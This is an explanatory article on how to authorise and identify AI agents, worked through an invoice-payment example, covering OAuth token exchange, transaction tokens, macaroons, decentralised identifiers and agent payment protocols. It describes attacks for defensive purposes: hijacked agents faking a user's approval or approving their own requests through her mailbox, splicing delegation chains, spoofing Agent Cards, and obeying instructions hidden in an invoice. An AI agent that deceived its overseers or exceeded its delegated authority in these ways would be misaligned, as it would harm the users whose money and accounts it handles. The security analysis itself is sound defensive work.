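Many agents ask the user to confirm an action by clicking in the agent's own window. Under Kasselman and colleagues' AIMS model, an agent can't treat that click as sufficient authorisation. The login server has to issue a grant that covers the action. This makes sense because the agent both draws the window and reports the answer. A hijacked agent could show one account and pay another, or report a click that never happened, and the payments API would have no evidence of what the user saw or clicked.

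Kasselman and colleagues suggest turning the click into a proper grant with Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), an OpenID protocol. Combined with the payment details above, it would work like this:

1. The orchestrator sends the login server a request that names Ana and contains the payment details.
2. The login server authenticates the orchestrator and sends a notification to Ana's phone.
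3. Ana reads the details on her phone and approves or refuses.
4. If she approves, the login server gives the orchestrator a token for this payment.
5. The payments API compares the order with the token and pays.

Ana's answer never passes through the orchestrator. NHIMG recommends keeping her approval separate from the ordinary permission check, which decides whether the agent may attempt the action. Her approval should let a permitted payment go ahead but shouldn't give the orchestrator any power that its role excludes.

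The agent must also have no access to the phone. If the login server emails Ana an approval link and she has given an agent access to her mailbox, the agent can approve its own request.

CIBA fits less well when the need for approval arises halfway through a job. The client, here the orchestrator, has to start the exchange, but it may have no indication that approval is necessary. Suppose the payments API detects that Northfield Paper's account changed yesterday. Under CIBA, the API can't request Ana's approval itself, so it has to refuse the order and rely on the orchestrator to request approval and try again. Kasselman and colleagues say this gap may need further specification work. Minutes of a working group meeting in June (IETF, 2026) record a debate over whether the application should handle these later approvals instead.

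Waiting for approval also causes problems. If Ana is in a meeting for an hour, the orchestrator's run may time out, and the supplier may send a corrected invoice. When the orchestrator resumes, it should check the facts again and ask for a new approval if the payee or the amount has changed.

### Approvals that nobody reads

All of this depends on Ana reading what she approves. NIST warns that relying too heavily on human approval creates a severe risk of "consent fatigue", the habit of approving by reflex.

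At 15 seconds each, 300 invoices a day would take Ana 75 minutes to check, and nearly all of them would be fine. Few people would still be comparing account details by the two-hundredth invoice.

The best answer to this objection is to ask Ana for approval much less often. She doesn't need to approve a 400-euro payment to a known supplier's account on file, because a mistake would be small and the company could probably get the money back. She should approve payments to new or changed bank accounts, large amounts, and anything the company can't reverse. If those are 2% of invoices, she gets six requests a day and has time to phone a supplier about one of them. An attacker who learns the threshold for large amounts will keep each payment just below it, so the company also needs a limit on the daily total for each supplier.

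NIST also mentions "flight plans", in which the user approves a set of actions in advance. Ana might approve paying invoices 4700 to 4720 to the accounts on file, up to 10,000 euros in total, and the orchestrator would ask her again only if it had to depart from the plan. The payments API has to enforce those limits itself, because a hijacked orchestrator could label any payment as part of the plan.

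A company can test whether the approvals work by occasionally sending Ana a decoy with a wrong account, which the login server discards if she approves it. The company needs a fair number of decoys to learn much, because even if Ana caught 20 out of 20, she could still be missing as many as one in seven, at 95% confidence.

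## Passing a user's authority along a chain of agents

Ana has approved the payment to Northfield Paper, but the orchestrator may not be the program that orders it. Suppose the orchestrator hands invoice 4711 to a separate agent that places payment orders for every department in the company. The easiest way to do this is to give the payment agent Ana's own token. Developers probably do it because it works the first time.

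The payment agent can then do everything the token allows, and so can any agent it passes the token to. Every log shows "ana". If one of the agents is hijacked, the company can't block it without blocking the others.

### Exchanging one token for another

Token exchange, the OAuth standard by Jones and colleagues, lets each agent swap the token it received for one that also names the agent. The payment agent would send the login server these fields:

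| Field | Value for invoice 4711 | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| `grant_type` | A fixed string for token exchange | Tells the server what kind of request this is |
| `subject_token` | The token from the orchestrator, which names Ana | Shows on whose behalf the agent is asking |
| `actor_token` | The payment agent's own credential | Shows who will use the new token |
| `subject_token_type`, `actor_token_type` | "Access token", "JWT" | Tell the server how to read the two tokens |
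| `audience` or `resource` | The payments API's name or address | Limits where the new token works |
| `scope` | `invoices:pay` | Limits what the new token permits |

The server checks both tokens and returns a new one. Decoded, its payload could look like this:

```
{"iss":"https://login.example",
"sub":"ana",
"aud":"https://payments.example",
"scope":"invoices:pay",
"exp":1796378700,
"act":{
  "sub":"spiffe://company.example/payer/c20a",
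  "act":{
    "sub":"spiffe://company.example/orchestrator/b81f"}}}
```

The subject (`sub`) is Ana. The outer `act` (short for "actor") is the payment agent, which is acting now, and the inner `act` is the orchestrator, which acted before it. A third agent would become the outer `act`, and the other two would move one level in. An agent that exchanges a token twice, for example to reduce what the token permits, can appear twice, so the number of levels can exceed the number of agents.

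Under the standard, the payments API may consider only the top-level claims and the current actor when deciding whether to allow a request. Earlier actors are "informational only", so the API can refuse the payment because of Ana or the payment agent, but not because the orchestrator was involved. This rule is sensible because the orchestrator never signed anything to confirm that it had handed the job on. The login server copied the inner entry from the token it received, and although the server's signature stops anyone from editing the list of actors afterwards, it doesn't confirm the handover.

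Most of the fields are optional, including `actor_token`. Whether the new token names an actor depends on how the company has configured its login server, and the only way to be sure is to decode a token and look. Jones and colleagues also let each company decide whether agents must authenticate themselves when they request an exchange. If agents don't have to, anyone with a stolen token can swap it for others.

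An agent that requests "read" and "pay" for both the invoice archive and the payments API is requesting all four combinations, so it should get a separate token for each service. The exchange leaves the old token valid and creates no lasting link between the old and new tokens, so cancelling Ana's original token doesn't automatically cancel the payment agent's.

### Authority that can only shrink

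A token that names every agent doesn't yet limit them. An agent's effective authority depends on what Ana may do, what she granted for this job, what the agent may do in its own right, and local policy, such as a ban on paying accounts that aren't on file. The payments API should allow an action only if all four permit it. If *R* stands for someone's own rights and *G* for the grant an agent receives, then

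*A*₀ = *R*(Ana) ∩ policy

*A*ᵢ = *A*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *G*ᵢ ∩ *R*ᵢ

where *A*ᵢ is the effective authority of the *i*-th agent. An intersection contains nothing that any of its parts lacks, so no agent can have more authority than the one before it. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) proves this by induction for chains of any length. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) uses the same intersection but counts only permissions that haven't expired.

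For invoice 4711, the authority could shrink like this:

| | Own rights | Grant received | Effective authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Up to 5,000 euros per invoice | None needed | Up to 5,000 euros per invoice |
| Orchestrator | Up to 2,000 euros per invoice | Up to 1,200 euros per invoice | Up to 1,200 euros per invoice |
| Payment agent | Up to 50,000 euros per invoice | Invoice 4711 only | Invoice 4711, up to 1,200 euros |

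The payment agent's own limit is high because it works for every department. Without the intersection, the orchestrator could use the payment agent to make payments that Ana isn't allowed to make, as Tymshare's customer used the compiler to overwrite a file. The last row still has a gap because the orchestrator's grant didn't include the invoice amount. The invoice is for 400 euros, but a hijacked payment agent could overpay by 800.

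The payments API has to ignore earlier actors, including the orchestrator, so it can't apply the orchestrator's limits. The login server therefore has to work out the intersection at every exchange and write the result into the top-level claims. A limit of 1,200 euros needs structured payment details like those in Ana's approval, because a scope such as `invoices:pay` can't express it. If an agent requests more authority than it holds, the server could reduce the request to what is allowed, but refusing it is better for payments because such a request suggests a mistake or an attack.

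Testing each grant separately does not limit total spending. If Ana meant 1,200 euros to cover the whole morning, the orchestrator could still grant ten payment agents 1,200 euros each. Every grant would pass the test, but together the agents could spend 12,000 euros. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes a system called Bounded Agents that keeps a running budget for the session. The system's guarantee assumes that it decides on requests one at a time, so servers that share a budget must check and update the budget in a single step, as with replay checks.

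A permission also has to mean the same thing from one service to the next. Zhou and Zhang point out that access to a document doesn't necessarily include authority to send it elsewhere. For example, Ana's permission to read every supplier's invoice doesn't by itself allow her invoice reader to upload those invoices to an outside text-recognition service.

### Joining parts of two chains

In February 2026 Chiradeep Chhaya sent the IETF's OAuth working group a paper called *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)*. It describes how a dishonest agent can get a genuine token for a delegation that never happened.

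Suppose the finance director has a treasury agent that passes work to a transfer agent, and Ana has never used either agent. An attacker who controls Ana's orchestrator obtains the transfer agent's credential, perhaps from a shared log or because he controls that agent too. He sends the login server Ana's token as the `subject_token` and the transfer agent's credential as the `actor_token`. Both are genuine, and the standard doesn't require the server to check that they belong to the same job. The server returns a correctly signed token that records a delegation from Ana's orchestrator to the transfer agent.

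The false entry here names the current actor, which counts in access decisions even though earlier actors don't. The payments API would therefore apply the transfer agent's limit instead of the orchestrator's. Only Ana's own rights, or a limit that the server had copied into the top-level claims, would still restrict the attacker. Chhaya adds that even informational entries end up in audit logs, where a false one can put the blame on the wrong agent.

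Chhaya worked from the text of the standard, so the paper doesn't show how many login servers would be vulnerable to this. He initially cited a flaw in Microsoft's Entra ID as a real example. Jeff Lombardo, a security specialist at Amazon Web Services, replied that the flaw came from an unsigned token and a missing check on which customer the token belonged to, and Chhaya conceded that the connection was weaker than he had claimed.

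Two checks together would stop the splice. In the first, the server requires the actor's credential to carry the name of the token's audience. The token that Ana's orchestrator holds names the orchestrator as its audience, so the server would reject the transfer agent's credential. But the orchestrator could get around this by first requesting a token with the transfer agent as its audience. The second check prevents this by accepting only agents that are allowed to act for Ana, as listed in a claim called `may_act` or set by an equivalent rule on the server. On its own, the second check would let through an agent that Ana uses but that has no part in this job.

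Matching names gets harder when every running agent has its own identity. The audience might be "payment agent" while the credential belongs to instance `c20a`, so the server needs a record of which instances belong to which service. Listing permitted actors in advance is also difficult because, as Ayesha Dissanayaka pointed out in the same discussion, an agent often finds out which other agents it needs only while the job is running. Dissanayaka, who is working on an OAuth draft for agents that act for users, suggested having the server check each new delegation. Chhaya supported this but listed two drawbacks: every hop adds a round trip to the login server, and if that server fails, no agent can delegate to any other.

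Lombardo argued against adding requirements to the standard, because each login server's operators have to weigh their own risks and because a full chain discloses past interactions. Chhaya replied that nobody can weigh a risk they haven't heard of, and he narrowed his request to asking that the specification name the attacks. Chhaya's argument seems better, since naming an attack adds no work for implementers.

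A company can check whether its server accepts spliced chains without waiting for the specification to change. A tester can create two test users and request a token exchange with the first user's token and the credential of an agent that only the second user employs. If the server issues a token, it has accepted a spliced chain.

### Other ways to carry the limits

A transaction token describes one job to every service that works on it. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) defines a single token service for each trust domain. When Ana's request arrives, that service issues a signed token containing her name, a transaction number, the workload that requested the token, the permitted purpose and details that must stay fixed, such as the invoice number. Each service working on the job checks the signature and passes the token on unchanged. The token should expire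 within minutes.

The amount is not known until the invoice reader has read the invoice. The token service may issue a replacement token with extra details, but it must not widen the permitted actions or change the user or transaction number. The orchestrator can therefore add "400 euros" later, although that figure is only as reliable as the orchestrator.

Because every agent in the chain holds the same token, a hijacked invoice reader could send it directly to the payments API. Tulshibagwale and colleagues forbid using a transaction token to prove who is calling, so the API has to authenticate the invoice reader separately and refuse the request because that agent isn't authorized to make payments. An attacker can also replay the token unless the API's servers share a list of the transaction numbers they have seen.

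An auditor should also look at jobs that start without a user's token, such as a scheduled payment run. The draft lets a workload request a transaction token for such a job by sending an unsigned statement of the user's name. The token service still has to authenticate the workload and confirm the scope from a source it trusts. But if the service's rules are loose, an intruder on one such workload could start payments in Ana's name.

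Transaction tokens work only within a trust domain. If the payments API belongs to a bank, the company's login server can issue a signed assertion about Ana. The agent exchanges this assertion at the bank's login server for a token that works there. Lombardo describes one draft for this, the Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant, as mostly two token exchanges, with each server making its own risk decision. The bank's server shouldn't issue a refresh token, which would let the agent renew its access by itself. Without one, the agent has to ask the company for a new assertion when the old one expires, and the company can refuse. However, the bank's server can't verify whether the company's server checked the chain properly, so a chain spliced at the company would look genuine to the bank.

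A holder can also narrow some tokens without contacting any server. The best-known kind is the macaroon, which uses a message authentication code (MAC). The login server shares a secret key *K* with the payments API and computes

*s*₀ = MAC(*K*, token number)

*s*₁ = MAC(*s*₀, "at most 1,200 euros")

It gives the orchestrator the token number, the restriction and *s*₁. The orchestrator adds its own restriction,

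*s*₂ = MAC(*s*₁, "invoice 4711 only")

and gives the payment agent everything except *s*₁. The payments API starts from *K*, repeats all three steps and compares the result with *s*₂. To remove the last restriction, the payment agent would need *s*₁, which it can't compute from *s*₂. It also can't move a restriction from another macaroon to gain anything, because adding a restriction only narrows the token. But a plain macaroon is a bearer token, and any service that holds *K* can create new ones.

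*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* extends the idea by having each principal sign the step in which it delegates. With public-key signatures, a service can then check the whole chain without a shared secret. Each signature should also cover the step before it. Suppose one long-running orchestrator works for both Ana and Ann, and signs "the payment agent may pay supplier invoices" while working for Ana. If the signature covers only that statement, an attacker can attach it to Ann's much larger grant. An orchestrator that gets a new identity for every run is safer, because each identity appears in only one person's chain.

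The draft *OAuth 2.0 Delegated Authorization* (2026) proposes something similar, in which a client passes on part of its rights in a subordinate token. AIP, which Zhou and Zhang describe in their survey, uses a signed credential to bind delegated authority to a specific invocation, so the payment agent would receive permission for one call. CAPMAS combines macaroons with software that chooses permissions by comparing their meaning with the task. Cryptography then stops later agents from widening those permissions, but it doesn't correct a first choice that was too broad.

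The same weakness affects authenticated delegation, a proposal by Tobin South and colleagues separate from their OpenID Foundation paper. According to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), the proposal adds credentials for agents to OAuth and OpenID Connect and translates permissions written in plain language into access rules that an auditor can read. A company can keep its existing login system, but somebody has to check the translation, since "pay the paper supplier" could become permission to pay any amount.

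| Design | Who must be online | Who can verify | What a dishonest agent in the middle can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token exchange | The login server, at every hop | Any service with the login server's public key | Join parts of two chains, if the server doesn't check for it |
| Transaction token | The token service, at the start and for each replacement | Any service in the trust domain | Reuse the token until it expires, but not change it |
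| Cross-domain assertion | Both organisations' login servers | The receiving login server, and its own services after that | Bring in a chain that it spliced at home |
| Macaroon | The login server at the start, then nobody | Only a service that has the secret key | Give the token to anyone, but not remove a restriction |
| Signed steps | The first issuer, then only the agents themselves | Any service with the signers' public keys | Move a step to another chain, if the signature doesn't cover the step before |
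| AIP | Whoever signs the credential, for every call | Any service with the signer's public key | Make or withhold the permitted call |
| Authenticated delegation | The login server, when it issues the credentials | Services that rely on that server | Use whatever the translated rules allow by mistake |

For payments inside one company, transaction tokens plus a separate check of each caller look most practical, because the transaction details stay fixed and the payments API can check them without calling another service. Signed steps suit agents that are often offline, or investigations that need proof of what each agent did.

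### When one agent can't be verified

*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) proves a narrower result than Rashidi's account of it suggests. Rashidi reports that a single unverifiable agent in a delegation chain undermines verification for every agent after it, which sounds as if one weak agent could ruin all the tokens described above.

Zhou's theorem concerns whether each agent ran its declared language model. A verifier checks this by rerunning that model on the recorded input and comparing the outputs. Suppose information passes from Ana to the orchestrator, then the invoice reader, then the payment agent, and the reader's model gives such varied answers that the comparison is useless. An attacker could have replaced that model unnoticed. Rerunning the payment agent would show only that it processed the reader's output correctly, and that output might be false. The same applies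 to every later agent, so nobody can trace their outputs back to Ana through an unbroken series of verified computations.

The proof assumes that people, organisations and certificate authorities are honest, that nobody can forge a signature, and that each sender signs the input it passes on. It follows almost directly from the definition of an unverifiable agent. The definition measures how far verification reaches by the position of the first unverifiable agent, but it gives the same value to a chain whose last agent is unverifiable and a chain with no unverifiable agents. This matters in Ana's job because the last agent makes the payment.

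An API can check an agent's authority without verifying which model the agent runs. In Zhou's own comparison, a system that does not check models still prevents forged chains and delegations that exceed the delegator's rights, but it fails to detect a replaced model and some tampering with outputs. The payments API can therefore establish that the payment agent may pay invoice 4711 and nothing else, even if nobody knows which model read the invoice.

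Zhou recommends putting a checkpoint after the unverifiable agent, such as a person, a second run or hardware that attests to what it executed. He also recommends using models with reproducible output in the middle of a chain. In his tests of nine models, the average similarity between repeated outputs (1 means identical) ranged from 0.987 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.169 for Kimi K2.5. For a payment, a simpler checkpoint is to look up the supplier's account in the company's register.

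A fully verifiable chain can still go wrong. If the declared model follows instructions in the invoice's small print, it will probably follow them again in a rerun, and the verifier will report a match.

### What the OpenID Foundation left open

In 2025, South judged that OAuth works well for agents operating within one trust domain while the user is present. South also listed several cases where OAuth may fall short, which later drafts address to very different degrees.

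Standards work is furthest along for passing authority from one organisation to another. The IESG (2026), which approves IETF standards, invited final comments until 11 May on a draft for carrying identity and authorisation across domains, and a new version followed in July. *Transaction Token Authorization Grant Profile for OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining* (2026), another draft, connects that draft to transaction tokens. The working group had also agreed on the transaction token draft by August but hadn't yet submitted it for approval.

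South's concern about agents that delegate to other agents has produced many proposals and no agreement. Several of them try to add what the `act` claim lacks:

- Nagabhushanaradhya (2025), in *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0*, records the permissions at each step and requires the recipient of one step to be the delegator of the next. Signatures on the individual steps are optional.
- Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0*, also record the limits set at each hop, and object that the login server writes the `act` claim without confirmation from the delegating agent.
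- Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define six profiles, some of which disclose only part of the chain. A bank could then check a payment without learning about every agent the company uses.
- McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, proposes one way of representing actors across several kinds of token.

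The first two both define a claim called `delegation_chain`, but their specifications for it differ. A service built for one that receives the other may reject a valid chain or, worse, skip a check. South had warned of this kind of fragmentation, though mainly between vendors.

The problem of authorizing work that continues after the user has left is partly solved. Token exchange allows a refresh token for such cases, but Chhaya points out that an agent could use it to keep renewing its access after Ana has withdrawn her consent, unless the server checks again at each renewal. Transaction tokens avoid this because their specification forbids refresh tokens. A job that waits over the weekend therefore needs a new transaction token on Monday, and the token service must check whether Ana still consents.

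Delegating authority to an agent that works for several people at once remains an unsolved problem. South found no popular protocol that supports it, and a token with one `sub` doesn't either. If Ana and Ann instruct the same agent in a group chat, limiting it to the rights they share would prevent it from doing anything that only Ann may do. Combining their rights would let Ana use Ann's. The agent could hold a token for each of them and choose one for each instruction, but it would have to identify correctly who gave each instruction.

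Agents that operate a web browser bypass this mechanism. If Ana's agent clicks through the bank's website in her logged-in browser, it never requests a token, and the bank's log shows "ana".

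## Recognising agents from outside the organisation

Northfield Paper, the supplier that sent invoice 4711, may use agents too. Suppose one of them sends Ana's orchestrator a message with a valid signature, saying that Northfield has changed banks. The signature shows that the sender controls a particular private key, but anybody can generate a key pair. The company's login server records which key belongs to each of its own agents, but it has no record of Northfield's keys, so the orchestrator needs other evidence that this key belongs to the supplier.

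### Linking a key to a company

A domain name usually links an outside agent to its organisation. Northfield publishes its agent's public key on its website, and the site's certificate ties the key to the domain. As with the payments API's address, the orchestrator has to get the right domain from a source other than the message. Otherwise an impostor can use `northfie1d.example`, with the digit 1 in place of the letter l.

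In Google's A2A protocol, an agent publishes an Agent Card that describes it. A simplified card for Northfield's agent could look like this:

```
{"name":"Northfield Paper billing agent",
"url":"https://agents.northfield.example/a2a",
"skills":["invoice status","bank details"],
"signatures":["..."]}
```

An impostor can copy the card to his own server. An unchanged copy is of little use to him, because the address in it still leads to Northfield, and if he changes the address, the signature no longer matches. But A2A makes signatures optional, so he can delete the signature and hope that the orchestrator accepts unsigned cards. He can also sign the altered card with his own key. A signature can include the address from which to download the public key, and an orchestrator that uses this address will download the impostor's key and find his signature valid. The orchestrator should accept only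 a key from the domain it already associates with Northfield.

A card with a genuine signature can still mislead. *AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by the security company Trustwave in which a malicious agent abuses its card to dominate task allocation without faking its identity. If the orchestrator's language model chooses between agents by reading their cards, it may send the invoices to the agent with the most exaggerated description.

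A registry lists many agents with their addresses and keys. Its entries are only as reliable as the checks its operator makes before adding them. Without them, an impostor can register "Northfield Paper Billing" before Northfield does. Strict checks still don't stop an impostor from breaking into the account that manages Northfield's entry and replacing the key.

Credentials for organisations go further and identify the legal entity. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) oversees a worldwide system of 20-character company codes, called LEIs. These codes are public, so quoting Northfield's code doesn't prove that an agent belongs to Northfield, but the system also has a signed version, the verifiable LEI. GLEIF vouches for an issuer, the issuer vouches for Northfield, and Northfield can vouch for people who act in its name. Northfield could add a signed statement for its billing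 agent's key. Faking this chain would require the private key of one of its signers. However, an impostor could found a company called Northfield Paper Trading and get a genuine credential for it, so the orchestrator has to compare the codes rather than the names.

For a supplier the company already pays, the safest course is probably to record the domain, the company code and the agent's public key in the supplier register, next to the bank account. The company should then confirm a new key by phone, as it would a new account number. This doesn't help when an unknown agent makes contact for the first time.

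### Decentralised identifiers and AgentDID

A decentralised identifier, or DID, is a name that its owner creates without asking a registrar. In one common type, software derives the name from a public key, so only the holder of the matching private key can prove control of the name. The DID points to a DID document, which lists the agent's current public keys and its address. A blockchain, a shared record that no single company controls, often serves as the directory for these documents.

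A verifiable credential can link a DID such as `did:ethr:0x742d...` to Northfield Paper, whose name does not appear in the DID itself. The credential is a signed statement from an issuer about the DID's owner. For example, a chamber of commerce could state that this DID belongs to Northfield. An impostor could set up an issuer with an equally official-sounding name, so the orchestrator needs a list of issuers it trusts.

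AgentDID, the system that Xu and colleagues built, combines the two. If Ana's orchestrator wants to check Northfield's agent, the protocol works like this:

1. Northfield generates two key pairs, one for managing the identity and one for the agent's daily use, and registers a DID on the blockchain.
2. The agent requests credentials from an issuer. The issuer checks who controls the agent, which model it runs, whether its tools work and whether it complies with relevant rules.
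3. When the two agents meet, the orchestrator sends a nonce.
4. Northfield's agent signs a presentation that contains the nonce and its credentials.
5. The orchestrator looks up the DID and checks the signature and the nonce. For each credential, it checks that the issuer is on its list, the signature is valid, the credential belongs to this agent and it hasn't expired.
6. The orchestrator sets a small test, such as summarising a new text, looking up the date and computing the text's hash within a time limit. This shows that the agent is online and its tools work.
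7. If the two have worked together before, each hashes its record of the conversation. Northfield's agent signs its hash, and the orchestrator compares the two.

Xu and colleagues prove that, even if an attacker controls the network and any number of agents, the probability that an honest verifier accepts a false identity or state is negligible, meaning it shrinks towards zero extremely fast as keys get longer. The theorem assumes unforgeable signatures, sound credentials, a hash function without practical collisions and a secure watermark, which the issuer uses to recognise the agent's model. The wider model also assumes that issuers and the people who register agents are honest. The proof also relies on the blockchain lookup returning the right key, although the theorem doesn't list that condition.

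The proof seems to miss two attacks. One is a relay of the kind Lowe found. The presentation in step 4, as Xu and colleagues describe it, contains the verifier's nonce but not the verifier's name. A malicious service that Northfield's agent logs in to could therefore pass the agent the orchestrator's nonce and forward the signed reply to the orchestrator. The proof covers an attacker who forges the agent's signature, but here the real agent produces it. Including the orchestrator's identifier in the signed presentation would stop the relay.

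The other attack concerns step 7. The proof treats a false hash of the conversation as a forged signature, but an agent controlled by an attacker has its own key, so it can sign any hash. It could keep an accurate copy of the conversation for hashing and give its language model a different one.

The measured times and fees are modest for an agent that lasts for months. Across 100 registrations on an Ethereum test network, registering a DID took 15.37 seconds on average and would have cost about $0.88 at average prices on the main network. Authentication took about 6.5 seconds, mostly spent waiting for the blockchain. The whole check took about 13.5 seconds whether one pair of agents ran it or 50 pairs ran it at once, though 50 pairs is a small test for a system intended for millions of agents.

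Registering short-lived agents this way is expensive and slow. Registering 300 invoice readers a day would cost about $264 a day, and each would wait 15 seconds to start a job that takes a minute. A company could avoid this by registering one DID for itself and signing short-lived credentials for its agents, which is close to what a login server already does.

### A formal definition of impersonation

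In October 2026, Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, proposed another identity system based on DIDs and defined impersonation formally. In simplified notation,

Impersonates(*x*, *v*, *σ*) = Accept(*v*, *σ*) ∧ Owner(*v*) ≠ *x*

Agent *x* commits impersonation if it presents an identifier *v* that belongs to someone else, with a signature *σ*, and the verifier accepts the proof.

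Under this definition, a contractor's agent that uses Northfield's key is an impersonator even if Northfield gave permission. A hijacked agent doesn't count as one, because it presents its own identifier.

Ramil and colleagues then prove that an attacker without Northfield's private key has only a negligible chance of passing as Northfield's agent. If the attacker presents Northfield's identifier, he has to forge a signature, which they assume nobody can do. If he presents his own identifier, the signature is valid, but the lookup returns his identity instead of Northfield's, provided that no two agents share an identifier. In the worked example, verifiers must also read only blockchain entries that the network can no longer reverse, since an attacker might otherwise tamper with the lookup instead of the signature.

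The second case protects a verifier only if it has the correct identifier to check against. In the worked example, a rival trading bot signs with its own DID while claiming to be a better-known bot. The lookup exposes the rival because the registry already links the better-known bot to a different DID. When an unknown agent first writes to Ana's orchestrator about a bank account, the orchestrator may have no entry linking Northfield to a DID, and the theorem doesn't provide a way to find the right DID.

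The theorem also doesn't cover stolen keys or rule out one person registering a thousand new agents. Ramil and colleagues rely on registration fees to discourage mass registration, but report no measured costs. At AgentDID's price, a thousand identities would cost $880, which wouldn't deter anyone hoping to redirect a large payment.

### Whether agents need new identifiers

Kasselman and colleagues see no need for a new kind of identifier, and their AIMS model reuses existing workload standards. An organisation that can be held legally liable almost always has a domain, certificates and a login server. Northfield can create a million identifiers under its own domain without asking anyone, and Ana's company has to trust only one issuer to recognise them all. Unlike AgentDID, these systems have also had decades of attacks and repairs by security researchers.

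Ramil and colleagues answer that central issuance depends on a registrar that everyone trusts and a single lasting address. They consider this a poor fit for agents that people copy and retire at machine speed, across platforms that don't trust each other. Xu and colleagues add that platforms often tie an agent's identity to themselves, so other platforms can't recognise the agent. An agent that changes providers may lose its name and its record of good conduct, and the provider can take both away.

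This is a good argument against platform accounts but a weaker one against domain names, because Northfield keeps its domain when it changes cloud providers. AgentDID also uses domains. One way its issuers can confirm who controls an agent is to find the DID on a website with verified domain ownership. Ramil and colleagues describe SPIFFE, the workload standard, as complementary and suggest that it could work underneath their system.

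Existing standards look sufficient for suppliers and banks. New identifiers would help most where no organisation vouches for the agent, for example when a private person moves an agent between providers and wants it to keep its reputation.

### Agents that customers send

An online shop has a harder time identifying agents than Ana's orchestrator does, because its visitors may use agents from companies it has no contract with. Suppose Ana asks a shopping agent to order printer paper from Northfield's website. Every browser sends its name in a User-Agent header, but the sender can write anything there. An agent can call itself Chrome to avoid attention, and a program that copies prices can use the name of a well-known agent that the shop lets in.

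Web Bot Auth, a proposal that an IETF working group took up in 2025, identifies agents by an HTTP signature instead of a name. The agent's operator publishes its public keys on its own domain, and each request includes their location. An online shop that receives a request can download the key, check the signature and distinguish the operator's agents from programs that only use their name. However, an operator may sign only the shop's host name and an expiry time. Anyone who captures such a request could then reuse the signature on another page of the same shop until it expires. The signature also doesn't show who sent the agent.

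Card networks are also trying to recognise agents. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, uses similar signatures from agents that Visa has approved, and can carry information that helps the shop recognise the customer. Mastercard's Agent Pay gives each agent its own substitute card number, so the cardholder can cancel the agent's access without replacing the card.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) adds evidence of what the customer wanted. In the version Google published in September 2025, this evidence takes the form of mandates, which are signed statements:

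- An intent mandate sets conditions in advance, such as "printer paper, at most 60 euros, by Friday". It lets the agent buy while Ana is away.
- A cart mandate covers one exact purchase. The shop signs the goods and the price, and Ana then approves them with a key on her own device.
- A payment mandate tells the card network and the bank that an agent took part, and whether the customer was present.

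A cart mandate is like Ana's approval of one exact payment. An intent mandate leaves more room for abuse, because a hijacked agent could buy overpriced paper from a look-alike shop and still meet every condition. The mandate should also name the permitted shops.

Adoption is hard to measure. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent began signing its web requests in 2025, and Google named more than 60 partner organisations for AP2, but a partner may not have processed any payments. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing from the consultancy Public Digital, found in August that some cloud agents sign their traffic and that agents were starting to pay by themselves "at the margins". Visits to US shops through links from AI services grew by 4,700% in the year to July 2025. The briefing notes that these visits started from a tiny number, came mostly from people doing research, and led to a purchase less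 often than other visits.

### An agent in the customer's own browser

None of these signatures arrive if the agent works inside Ana's browser. Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity, has an optional Assistant of this kind. According to a court's account, summarised in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026), the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. The browser then carries them out.

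The shop communicates only with the browser, so it receives the same cookies from the same computer and home connection as when Ana clicks for herself. Unusually fast or regular clicking may reveal the Assistant, but some people also click fast. Even if the shop were certain it had found an agent, it wouldn't know whether Ana had asked for the purchase, because an intruder controlling her browser would look the same.

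Loosemore advises organisations to treat a valid session as evidence that someone controls the account, not as proof that a human acted. When an agent identifies itself, the service should check who runs the agent, what the person allowed, and whether the action stays within the service's own limits. In the briefing's diagram, the first check is "No signature, no entry". That rule can apply only to a separate channel for agents, because on the ordinary website it would lock out every human customer.

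For agents that don't identify themselves, Loosemore recommends controlling the action:

- a cap on how much an account can spend or change
- a fresh question to the person before anything unusual or irreversible
- a receipt that shows what happened
- a way to challenge or undo it

These controls work the same whether Ana, her agent or an intruder is clicking, so the shop doesn't need to know who it is. But the question and the receipt have to go somewhere the agent can't reach, such as Ana's phone, where she gets her approval requests. The shop can easily cancel a parcel that hasn't left the warehouse, but a bank transfer is very hard to reverse, so a bank might instead hold the first payment to a new account for a day.

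Loosemore bases some of this on early payment schemes and admits not knowing whether the approach will work for benefits, health or housing. A spending cap, for example, is little use when the agent is appealing a refused benefit.

### Amazon against Perplexity

Amazon wants agents like Comet's to identify themselves. In a letter of 31 October, Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of trying to conceal Comet's activity in the Amazon store by misidentifying Comet as Google Chrome. Comet is built on Chromium, the open-source code behind Chrome, and Chromium-based browsers commonly include "Chrome" in the name they send to websites, so the name alone is weak evidence of intent to deceive. Amazon sued on 4 November. According to PPC Land, Amazon's complaint also accused Perplexity of refusing to identify its agents after repeated requests.

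On 9 March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of Amazon accounts. The court considered Perplexity's access unauthorised because Amazon hadn't permitted the access, even if the customers had. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, paused the order before it took effect.

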